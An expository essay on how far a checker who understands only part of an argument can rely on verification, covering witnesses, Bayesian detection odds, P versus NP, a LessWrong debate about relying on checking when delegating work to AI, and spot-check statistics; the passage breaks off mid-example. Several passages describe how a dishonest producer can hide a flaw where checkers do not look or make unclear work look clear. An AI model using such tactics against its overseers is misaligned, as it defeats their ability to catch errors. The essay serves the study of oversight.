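# Producing and checking complex arguments: how far someone who understands only part can rely on verification

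## What does it mean to check an argument one could not have produced?

Checking an argument means examining it to decide whether to accept it. People often do this with work they could not have done themselves. For example, a judge weighs a forensic chemist's report, and a journal editor prints a proof that took its author ten years. The person or system that finds and writes the argument is the *producer*, and the one that decides whether to accept it is the *checker*. An argument is a chain of *steps*, each a single inference that is either correct or flawed given what comes before it. The checker usually puts in far less effort than the producer and often has less skill. Whether that is good enough has become a pressing question now that AI systems help write arguments as long as Levent Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof has about 17 million lines of code,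 too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 is a small example. The simplest method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one leaves no remainder. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, divides evenly and gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Checking this answer takes one multiplication, compared with the 23 divisions needed to find it.

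The gap between the time it takes to factor a number and the time it takes to check the factors widens quickly as the numbers grow. RSA, an encryption system from 1977, depends on this gap, and a public list of "RSA numbers" has been open for people to try to factor since 1991. In 2020 a team factored the 250-digit entry, RSA-250, using 2,700 years of processor-core time (*New record set for cryptographic challenge*, 2020). A computer can multiply the two 125-digit factors together in well under a thousandth of a second. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow. In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had a fast method, but nobody had published one by early December, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported no damage to RSA.

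### An answer, a witness, an argument

The word "checking" covers three different jobs, and the claim "no prime below 80 divides 8,051" can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the producer states only the claim. Unless the checker finds a shortcut, they can judge it only by redoing the 22 divisions. An answer key would help. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to verify than to solve, points out that anyone with the key can mark a competition maths problem. But the checker is then relying on the person who did the work earlier.

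Now suppose the producer also supplies the factors 83 and 97. The checker multiplies them, gets 8,051, and confirms with a few small divisions that both are prime. This settles the claim, because a number has only one factorisation into primes, so no other prime can divide 8,051. Such supporting information is called a *witness* or, in some textbooks, a "certificate".

With a good witness, a checker can confirm a result without trusting its producer or knowing how it was found. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits on X followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Lu's only explanation was a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* guessed that Lu had spent months testing randomly chosen primes, and noted that a single division would confirm the result.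 The guess was wrong. Lu's technical write-up, summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), described a well-known factoring algorithm that ran for about 4,900 GPU-days over roughly two weeks. Outsiders could still confirm that the number divided RSA-260 while they were mistaken about how Lu had found it.

The third job is to judge a whole argument, step by step. Here the producer hands over 22 lines of the form "8,051 = 7 × 1,150 + 1, so 7 does not divide it", and a conclusion. The checker has to go through every line, because no single calculation covers them all and one wrong line could conceal a divisor. A written proof can also serve as a witness if the checker can run through every step quickly and mechanically, so the border between the two jobs depends on how much work the checking takes. Most arguments that people care about,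 such as legal opinions and engineering safety cases, take much more work to check than multiplying two numbers.

Whatever the job, the checker also has to make sure that the argument addresses the right claim. A correct argument about 8,015 is no use to somebody who asked about 8,051. In technical work, this kind of mismatch can be very hard to see. Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, treats checking that the formal statement means what the informal question meant as a separate layer of verification from checking that the steps follow.

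### Soundness and completeness

Two properties describe how good a method of checking is. One method of checking the claim "N is not prime" is to accept it if the producer supplies two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is N.

*Soundness* means that the method rarely or never accepts a false claim. The number 8,053 is prime, so if someone claims that it isn't, every pair they offer will fail the multiplication check. This method is therefore perfectly sound. *Completeness* means that the method accepts a true claim when the producer supports it properly. The claim that 8,051 is not prime passes with 83 and 97, and every other non-prime also has a pair that passes. A true claim can still fail without proper support, for example if the producer writes 38 instead of 83.

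A checker can easily be sound by rejecting every claim, or complete by accepting every claim. Being both with limited effort is harder. Suppose a checker is given two proposed factors of a number and compares only the last digit of their product with the last digit of the number. This method is complete, because a correct pair always gives the right last digit. But it isn't sound. Both 7 × 1,159 and 8,053 end in 3, so the checker would accept that 8,053 is not prime, when it is.

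### Three kinds of partial checker

Anyone can do the whole check on 83 and 97, but the checker of a long argument is often a *partial checker*, who can read or understand only some of the steps. Someone can become a partial checker in at least three ways, and these call for different remedies.

One reason a person could not have produced an argument is lack of time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses a 166-page proof from OpenAI about blow-up (solutions of an equation becoming infinite in finite time) and says that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has read it in full, though people presumably still could. A checker who lacks only time can follow any step but has to choose which ones to check.

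A reader may also lack the expertise to check an argument. Even professional mathematicians can often barely follow the abstracts of papers from a neighbouring field, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, and some research areas have fewer than a dozen people working in them. An analyst who meets a geometric lemma in the middle of a proof may have plenty of time and still be unable to tell whether it holds. They would have to learn the geometry or ask a geometer.

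The last kind of partial checker follows every step but misses how the steps fit together. If the producer ends the earlier list of 22 correct divisions with "therefore 8,051 is prime", the conclusion is false. Showing that a number is prime by trial division requires trying every prime up to its square root, which here is just under 90, and the list stops at 79. It leaves out 83, the only prime in that range that divides 8,051. A checker who is good at division but doesn't know the square-root rule will find no error in any of the 22 lines, even on a second check. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on the future of pure mathematics, describes this sort of failure when it discusses the trained person who can find, in otherwise impeccable reasoning, the one link "attached to nothing".

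Checkers of this last kind may become more common. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes that when a proof could be confirmed only by people reading it, those readers came to understand the result in the process. Its example of confirmation without understanding is AlphaGeometry, a program that solves Olympiad geometry problems. One of the program's solutions has more than a hundred deduction steps, many of which its developers found extremely tedious to read. A person could check every step and still have no idea why the theorem is true. It is less clear how many errors people would miss by checking this way. The worry is strongest for informal arguments, where the wording can hide a gap between two steps.

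### What "I found no flaw" is worth

Someone who can check only part of an argument usually reports that nothing seemed wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) reviewed the available assessments of ten AI-written results and identified no confirmed, substantive error remaining in the main ones. It added that this does not rule out unresolved gaps or parts that reviewers had not fully verified. How much should a report like that change the confidence of someone who hasn't read the proofs?

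It depends on what the search would have turned up if there had been something to find. Call an argument correct if all its steps are. Let *d*, the *detection probability*, be the chance that the check would expose a flaw if the argument had one, and let *f* be the rate at which the checker wrongly rejects correct arguments. A correct argument then survives the check with probability 1 − *f*, and a flawed one survives with probability 1 − *d*. By Bayes' rule, when the checker reports no flaw,

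$$\text{odds that the argument is correct, after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-f}{1-d}$$

Start from even odds, with a checker who never rejects a correct argument (*f* = 0). If *d* is 30%, the odds go from 1 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which is a probability of about 59%. If *d* is 90%, they go to 10, or about 91%. So a clean report from a checker who would catch three flawed arguments in ten is worth nine percentage points, which is not much. The starting point matters as well:

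| Confidence before the check | After, if *d* = 30% | After, if *d* = 90% | After, if *d* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 59% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the top row, where most of the source's arguments are bad, an argument that passes the check has only about an even chance of being sound, even though the checker catches nine in ten flawed ones.

Wrong rejections only slightly weaken a report that finds no error. For an argument that starts at even odds of being correct, and a checker that rejects 90% of flawed arguments (*d*), raising the rate of wrong rejections (*f*) from 0 to 20% lowers the final confidence from 91% to 89%. Wrong rejections weaken a report that something is wrong much more. A rejection is conclusive when *f* is 0, but when *f* is 20%, the rejected argument still has about an 18% chance of being correct. If *f* equals *d*,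 the checker rejects good and bad arguments at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information.

The hard part in practice is knowing *d*, and *d* is not a fixed property of the checker. It changes with the kind of flaw. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives two 135-digit factors for a 270-digit number, found with Anthropic's Claude. A reader with a pencil can test the last three digits: the factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. What would that test have caught? If the two factors had been random digits, almost certainly the fraud, since random endings would pass only about once in 2,500 tries. If the factors were right except for one miscopied digit somewhere among the 270, the test would have noticed only a slip in the last three places of either factor, so *d* is about 2%. And against a forger who expected this test, *d* is zero, because any digits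 at all can go in front of 919 and 489. The checker does the same sum in all three cases. (The full multiplication has none of these weaknesses, and a computer does it at once.)

Adding more checkers raises *d*, though often by less than it would if their misses were independent. With independent misses, two readers who each catch 30% of flawed arguments would catch 51% between them, and ten would catch 97%. But readers tend to miss the same things. In 1693 Isaac Newton was asked whether a player is more likely to throw at least one six with six dice or at least two sixes with twelve. He correctly chose the first and gave both a calculation and a short logical argument. The logical argument fails because it ignores the probability of a six, which affects the answer. If the dice are replaced with coins and sixes with heads, the second outcome becomes more likely, with a 99.7% chance of at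 least two heads in twelve tosses and a 98.4% chance of at least one in six. Stigler pointed out the error about three centuries later, in *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist*, and could find no earlier comment on it. He suggests that some readers may have skimmed the old-fashioned prose, and that others may have noticed something was off but held back from accusing Newton, particularly since his numbers were right.

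A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. One example is "8,051 ends in 1, and no number ending in 1 is prime, so 8,051 is not prime". The second premise is false, since 11 and 31 are prime, but the conclusion is true because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding the flaw removes the support that the argument gave, so the conclusion has to be judged on other grounds. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper about estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, relies on the same distinction between an argument and its conclusion. It holds that a risk estimate is conditional on the argument behind it being correct, so anyone who uses the estimate has to allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong.

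Whether the argument is correct and whether its conclusion is true therefore need separate probabilities. If *q* is the probability that the argument is correct, and *r* is the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument is flawed, then, as long as the premises are true, the conclusion has probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. The weak check described earlier left *q* at 59%. If the conclusion was already very plausible, with *r* at 90%, its probability is about 96%. If it was a surprising claim with little other support, with *r* at 10%, its probability is about 63%, nearly all of which comes from the chance that the argument is correct.

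## Is checking always easier than producing?

Multiplying 83 by 97 to check that they give 8,051 takes less work than finding those factors. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work problems take, has a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than producing. Most researchers in the field believe it, but nobody has proved it. It also covers only one family of problems, and outside that family checking can be harder than producing, or impossible.

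### P, NP and co-NP

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions, such as "does this number have a factor below 100?", by how the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. They call a method fast if the number of steps it takes on an input of *n* symbols is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. For 100 symbols, *n*³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer that does a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

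*P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer fast. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check fast. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) compares NP problems to jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku, which are easy to check once somebody has solved them. *co-NP* is the class in which every "no" has such a witness. Every question in P is also in NP and co-NP, because a checker who can answer the question fast needs no witness.

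In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Even a network of 1,000 people contains about 5 × 10²⁶³ groups of 300.

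This problem is one of tens of thousands that are equivalent, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. If P = NP, such a method exists, and every question whose "yes" is fast to check is also fast to answer. The witness would also be fast to find. Someone who could quickly learn whether a network contains 300 mutual friends could remove one user and ask again, leaving that user out if the answer was still "yes" and restoring them if it wasn't. Once they had done this for every user, only the 300 friends would remain.

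### Gödel's letter

Mathematical proof has the same structure, and the logician Kurt Gödel noticed this before complexity theory existed. In March 1956 he wrote about this to the mathematician John von Neumann. According to Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, the letter came to light only around 1989, and its main question can be regarded as the first formulation of P versus NP.

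Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, imagined a machine that takes a statement *F* in first-order logic (a formal language with "for all" and "there exists") and a number *n*, and determines whether *F* has a proof *n* symbols long. Such a machine is easy to build, since it can try every string of that length. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols and a proof of 100, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings to try, whereas checking one of them takes little more than a read-through. If Ψ(*F*, *n*) is the number of steps the machine needs, then

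$$\varphi(n) = \max_F \Psi(F, n)$$

is the number it needs for the hardest statement. Gödel wanted to know how slowly φ(*n*) could grow for the best possible machine. He stated that it must grow at least in proportion to *n*. Peter Clote and Jan Krajíček, in their notes to Gödel (1956), add that Samuel Buss presented a proof of this bound in 1992.

Gödel wrote that if φ(*n*) grew only like *n* or *n*², machines could entirely take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. A mathematician could pick *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any longer. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible. It would cut the number of steps from *N*, the number of candidates, to something like log *N*, and he knew of similar cuts for other problems. He wondered about testing whether a number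 is prime, where trial division needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur found a fast method for this.

It is still not known whether proofs in general are easier to check than to find. Deciding whether *F* has a proof of *n* symbols is a problem in NP, with the proof itself as the witness, and it is as hard as any problem in NP. So some machine keeps φ(*n*) below a fixed power of *n* if and only if P = NP. If P ≠ NP, checking a proof would still be fast, but no method would quickly find a short proof of every statement that has one.

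P ≠ NP is a claim about the hardest cases, and it has less bearing on any particular proof than people often assume. *Computational Complexity* points out that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow to use. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast by the definition, but it needs 10³⁰⁰ steps for an input of 1,000 symbols. P ≠ NP could also be true even if programs do well on the problems people care about. A machine can find a very long proof of one theorem without having a fast method for all theorems.

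### Where the question stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every fast algorithm fails, including every possible neural network of practical size. Fortnow sees no good way to do that.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons why most researchers believe P ≠ NP, and notes that neither is a proof. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. The second is that a fast method for just one of the equivalent problems would give fast methods for every problem in NP, which seems too much to hope for.

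The first reason looks weaker than it did a year ago. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a formula built from three-part clauses, and it holds that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The conjecture survived for 27 years. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

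$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the *O*, the fraction that multiplies *n* is still about 0.97 for a million variables. So the gap between finding and checking is smaller than the conjecture implied, but still large.

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a result that pointed the other way: VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a limit on them may not apply more generally. Scott Aaronson,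 a complexity theorist, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis fell. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he raised it to 96%.

Aaronson and Fortnow agree on the answer but disagree about how far off the proof is. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, while Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that it was not far off. For a few narrower tasks, such as multiplying matrices, researchers have already proved a gap between producing and checking.

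### Why it is harder to show that something does not exist

If a network contains 300 mutual friends, their names are the witness. If it doesn't, the producer could list every group of 300 people and show that each includes two who aren't friends, but that list would be far too long to read, and no shorter kind of evidence is known to work for every network. The question "Is this network free of such groups?" is therefore in co-NP, and nobody knows whether it is also in NP.

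Many claims that people want checked are claims that something never happens. For example, someone may want to know that a program that takes a 64-bit number as input never crashes. A single input that crashes it is enough to show that it can crash. Showing by testing that it never does would require trying all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second. A proof about the program's structure may cover every input at once, but no general method guarantees that a short proof exists.

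Checking that a written argument contains no flawed step is much easier than checking that a program works on every input or that a system resists every attack. Every place where the argument could be flawed is on the page, so a checker who can follow the whole argument needs 500 checks for 500 steps. Programs and systems are harder to check because the list of inputs or attacks to rule out is vastly longer than the program or system itself.

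Sometimes there is a short witness for an absence. "97 is prime" means that no smaller number except 1 divides it, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 how to support such a claim without testing every smaller number. The witness for 97 is the number 5, together with the fact that the only prime factors of 96 are 2 and 3. Dividing 5^96 by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 96 by 2 and by 3 gives the exponents 48 and 32, and 5^48 and 5^32 leave remainders of 96 and 35. Since neither is 1, the powers of 5 must pass through 96 different remainders before they repeat, which can happen only if 97 is prime. For a larger prime, the witness must also include similar evidence for the factors, but it stays short. According to MIT Technology Review, this method put primality in NP more than 25 years before the Kanpur result put it in P.

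The length of evidence required also depends on the kind of reasoning the checker accepts. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), an introduction written partly for children, explains that showing why a puzzle has no solution may take a short note or a very long book. One of its examples is that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit in *n* holes without sharing. Anyone who can count sees this immediately, but in some weak systems of logic that have no means of counting, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with *n*.

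Whether a better proof system could always give a short proof that no solution exists depends on whether NP equals co-NP. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that the two are equal exactly if some proof system with fast checking has a polynomial-length proof of every formula that is true under all assignments. Most complexity theorists expect that no such system exists. If they are right, then P ≠ NP as well, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a question in P gives another question in P. But P could differ from NP even if there were always short proofs that no solution exists.

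### Short statements, enormous proofs

Every question in NP has a limit on how long its witnesses need to be. Proofs in general have no such limit, which follows from two facts in Gödel's letter. A machine can test whether a statement has a proof of a given length, but no machine can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof at all, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936.

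No computable function *f* can guarantee that every provable statement of *n* symbols has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. If one did, a machine could determine whether any given statement was provable by computing *f*(*n*) and checking every possible proof up to that length, but no machine can determine this for every statement.

This is true however fast *f* grows. Take *f*(*n*) = 10ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the statement. Infinitely many provable statements have no proof of 10ⁿ symbols or fewer, because if there were only finitely many, one could raise *f* to cover them. Some of these statements are longer than 80 symbols, so their proofs could not be written out even with one symbol for every atom in the observable universe. Each line of such a proof would be as easy to check as any other, but there would be too many lines for any checker, human or machine.

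It is usually impossible to tell in advance whether a theorem with a short statement has only long proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, fits on one line. If its first proof took 17 million lines, a much shorter one might still exist.

Computer programs behave in a similar way. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a witness, because a checker can run it for that long and watch it stop. But no computable function of *n* limits how long a program of *n* symbols can run before it halts. And no sound method of checking provides a witness for every program that never halts.

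### Writing a program that halts

Halting is also the central example in a dispute about how much P ≠ NP would show. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2022) argued that people draw too broad a lesson from P ≠ NP. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and the practical question behind the post was whether people can safely hand work to AI systems and rely on checking the results.

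Wentworth noted that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So P ≠ NP means only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy, which is much less impressive than the claim that checking is easier in general. As an example outside NP, he pointed out that writing a program that halts is trivial, while deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable.

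The example is correct, but the two tasks don't match, because the writer can pick one simple program while the checker has to handle any program. One commenter under Wentworth's post observed that "generate" had changed its meaning, from finding a solution to a given problem to finding a problem that has a given solution. Another offered the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. A producer can multiply 83 by 97 to get one. The two factors are a perfect witness, but the producer doesn't pass them on. Someone who sees only the product, 8,051, apparently has to factor it to learn that it is a semiprime.

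Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made the general version of this objection. She pointed out that P and NP are classes of questions and don't specify what sort of evidence the checker gets. If the question is fixed, and any form of evidence is allowed as long as the method of checking it is sound and complete, then checking can never be harder than solving. To prove this, she takes an algorithm *A* that finds a proof whenever there is one and otherwise answers "nope", and defines a new system in which the "proof" is a blank page, which the checker ignores and runs *A* instead. The new system is sound and complete, and checking in it takes no more computation than solving did.

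Wentworth's example and Kosoy's theorem are both true. Judging a bare object is sometimes no easier than making one like it, as his example shows, but she proves that for a given question, the best form of checking is never harder than finding the answer. Once the question is fixed, halting even becomes an extreme case in favour of checking. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but a checker who knows the number of steps can confirm any correct "yes".

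However, Kosoy's theorem offers little help to a weak checker. The checker with the blank page repeats all the work, which for "no prime below 80 divides 8,051" means the same 22 divisions. The theorem compares two tasks for someone who can do both, but a partial checker usually can't run *A*. Such a person benefits from what Kosoy called the non-trivial part, which is that some problems have a form of evidence that is easy to check but intractable to find. This is P ≠ NP again, which is unproved.

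### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, who has worked on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, doubted that the halting example mattered much for delegation. In his reply to Wentworth, he suggested that most people believe checking is easier because of their experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

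He compared the halting problem to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do it by making a twelve-inch pile, while a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. But a customer who receives the second pile needs neither, because they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts if it finds one, can ask for a different program.

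Another commenter noted that website owners already do something like this. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so most sites avoid the problem by restricting visitors to a simpler format in which harmful code is much easier to rule out.

This policy keeps soundness but gives up some completeness. "Accept a program only if it has no loops and no recursive calls" is a sound test for halting that takes almost no effort, but it rejects nearly every useful program. How much completeness the policy loses depends on whether a clear version of the work exists and whether the producer can find it. A producer can always make a taller pile of sand, but some theorems have no shorter proof, and a checker who keeps sending the work back will then never get a proof they can read. Christiano's reply holds for the many tasks where the producer can make the work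 clearer, and it is compatible with everything Wentworth said about arbitrary programs.

### When someone is trying to fool the checker

Wentworth answered that borderline cases were only one symptom of a broader difficulty, which is that checking has to work for every input, and an adversary will look for the inputs on which it fails. Sending back unclear work doesn't help against a producer who makes unclear work look clear, because the checker then misjudges what to send back. He also thought that everyday experience gives a biased sample, because people outsource the tasks that are easy to check and so remember those. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence.

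Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either. He conceded that fraudsters face a meaningful chance of being caught rather than a very high one, but argued that a meaningful chance is enough for delegation.

Whether a weak check is enough depends on what it is for. Suppose each check catches a fraud 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, a producer who cheats on ten jobs gets away with all of them less than 3% of the time, so anybody who wants to stay in business has a good reason to be honest. But for a single piece of work in which one hidden flaw would be a disaster, passing the same check only raises the chance that the work is sound from 50% to 59%. Christiano's claim fits the case of repeated jobs, and Wentworth's worry fits the case of a single piece of work.

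Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because an attacker can hide one in a single place while a defender has to check everywhere. His main argument was that a correct report of a hole is usually easy to confirm, and that AI systems could write such reports. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise even after someone had explained it.

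This is the difference between NP and co-NP again, so two of the claims are compatible. "There is a hole here" has a short witness, while "there are no holes" generally has no known short witness. A third commenter pressed the second point by asking when people can conclude that no problems are left if an AI system keeps reporting them and people keep fixing them. The reports alone never establish this, and the probability that the search detects a problem is especially hard to estimate against an adversary.

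Christiano and Wentworth did disagree about how often people can't recognise a real flaw even after someone points it out. Christiano hadn't seen good examples. Wentworth replied that the lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because even if such flaws were common, people would mostly fail to notice them and would struggle to confirm one that somebody showed them. As indirect evidence, he cited the notorious unreliability of juries, which suggested to him that a lawyer can sometimes point out the hole in the other side's case without an ordinary juror being able to verify it.

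The jury example is weak support. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that jurors may go wrong because the court explained the criteria badly or because they chose to ignore them, and that the example is relevant only if jurors sincerely try to apply the criteria and fail. The example also needs evidence that verdicts are unreliable given the arguments the lawyers made in court, not just given the facts of the case.

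Christiano had somewhat better evidence from the results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. But a judge has to understand a trick to reward it, so the contest probably selects for flaws that people can follow, which is the kind of filter Wentworth was worried about.

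Before leaving the discussion, Christiano proposed a way around this problem. One can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how much expertise each one needs, rather than ask whether some flaws are literally impossible to recognise. Software is a good place to look, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability but can't get anyone to follow the explanation can still break into the system. A successful attack that the checker never understood would be the sort of counterexample that Wentworth thought would go unobserved. A critic of a business plan or a legal opinion can't demonstrate a flaw this way, and may have no way to prove it if nobody understands the explanation.

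## How much can be learned by checking only a few steps?

Even a checker who would recognise any flaw on sight has to look at the right step first. Someone with time for only 100 steps out of 1,000 can pick those 100 at random, which makes the reading a *spot check*. What it reveals depends mainly on how many flaws there are. If *k* of the *n* steps are flawed, a random pick misses them with probability 1 − *k*/*n*, so *m* picks have a detection probability of about

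$$d \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^m$$

The formula allows the same step to come up twice. A checker who never repeats a step does slightly better, and gets these chances of hitting at least one flaw in an argument of 1,000 steps:

| Flawed steps | 20 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 88% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

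If a tenth of the steps in an argument are flawed, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a flaw, whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million. If only one step is flawed, the same chance requires 950 checks in the shorter argument and 950,000 in the longer one. Suppose a checker thinks the 1,000-step argument is equally likely to have no flaws or exactly one. By Bayes' rule, checking 100 steps and finding nothing should raise their confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 53%.

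These figures assume a checker who recognises every flawed step they read. A checker who recognises a flawed step only half the time has a 64% chance, not 88%, of catching at least one of the 100 flaws in 20 checks. Someone who samples only the non-geometric steps because they lack expertise in geometry will never find a flaw in the geometry, however many steps they read. The checker also has to choose steps unpredictably. A dishonest producer who knows that the checker always reads the introduction and the last ten steps can put the flaw in the middle.

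### Why a low error rate is not enough

Spot checks are good at estimating an error rate, and for many purposes an error rate is all that anyone needs. An auditor who finds that 1% of a company's expense claims are wrong knows roughly how much money is at stake. But if a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, one bad step is enough to remove its support. If each of 1,000 steps is correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99% per step it is about 1 in 23,000. (David Hume built a sceptical argument on doubts that compound in a similar way.)

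For a checker to be 90% sure that all 1,000 steps are correct, the error rate per step must be no higher than about one in 9,500. A spot check can't establish a rate that low. If 100 random steps all turn out to be correct, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a 3% rate would produce that result about one time in 20. At that rate, an argument of 1,000 steps is almost certain to contain a flaw. Ruling out a rate above one in 9,500 with 95% confidence would take more than 28,000 checks that find no errors. The argument has only 1,000 steps, so most of the evidence would have to come from the producer's other work.

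The 37% also depends on the errors being independent, and often they aren't. Someone who misunderstands a definition tends to get every step that uses it wrong. Suppose a producer still averages one flaw per argument, but the flaws come ten at a time, in one argument out of ten. Then 90% of the arguments are entirely correct, and 100 random checks expose a flawed one 65% of the time. Clustered errors therefore make a partial checker's job easier. The job is harder when a careful producer makes one isolated slip, or when a dishonest producer needs only one false step.

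### Dividing the steps among several readers

Ten readers who can each manage 100 steps could together read the whole argument, but they have to coordinate. If each independently picks 100 steps at random, any given step has only a 65% chance of being read. If they divide the argument into ten parts, every step gets read, and they will find a lone flaw that anyone could see by looking at the step that contains it.

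Mathematicians worked this way to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) describe the proof in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. It filled an estimated 15,000 pages, and members of a large team each proved some of its many difficult lemmas. Babai and colleagues doubted that any one person had been able to check all the parts.

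Such a team can miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. In the false proof that 8,051 is prime, one reader could correctly confirm the 22 divisions and another the square-root rule. Neither would notice that the divisions stop short of the square root, because neither was assigned to compare the divisions with the rule.

An argument in ten parts has nine connections between parts if each part relies only on the one before, and as many as 45 if any part can use results from any earlier part. One way to check these connections is to assign a separate reader, who confirms that each result was proved under the conditions in which a later part uses it. That reader doesn't have to follow the proofs, but does need every part to list its assumptions in full. Writers of prose rarely do this, and a word such as "cost" or "safe" can change its meaning between chapters even when each chapter is internally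 consistent.

### A random test that involves every entry

A spot check can easily miss a single flaw because each look covers only one place. For some tasks, a checker can combine all the places so that a flaw anywhere is likely to affect the result. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind in 1977 for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

The ordinary way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* is to pair each row of *A* with each column of *B*, multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the results. Each of the *n*² entries takes *n* multiplications, so the whole product takes *n*³. Suppose a producer claims that the product is *C*. The checker flips *n* coins to make a column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and rejects *C* if this differs from *C* times *r*. A correct *C* always passes because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*,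 so the test is complete.

Here is a case with one wrong entry:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

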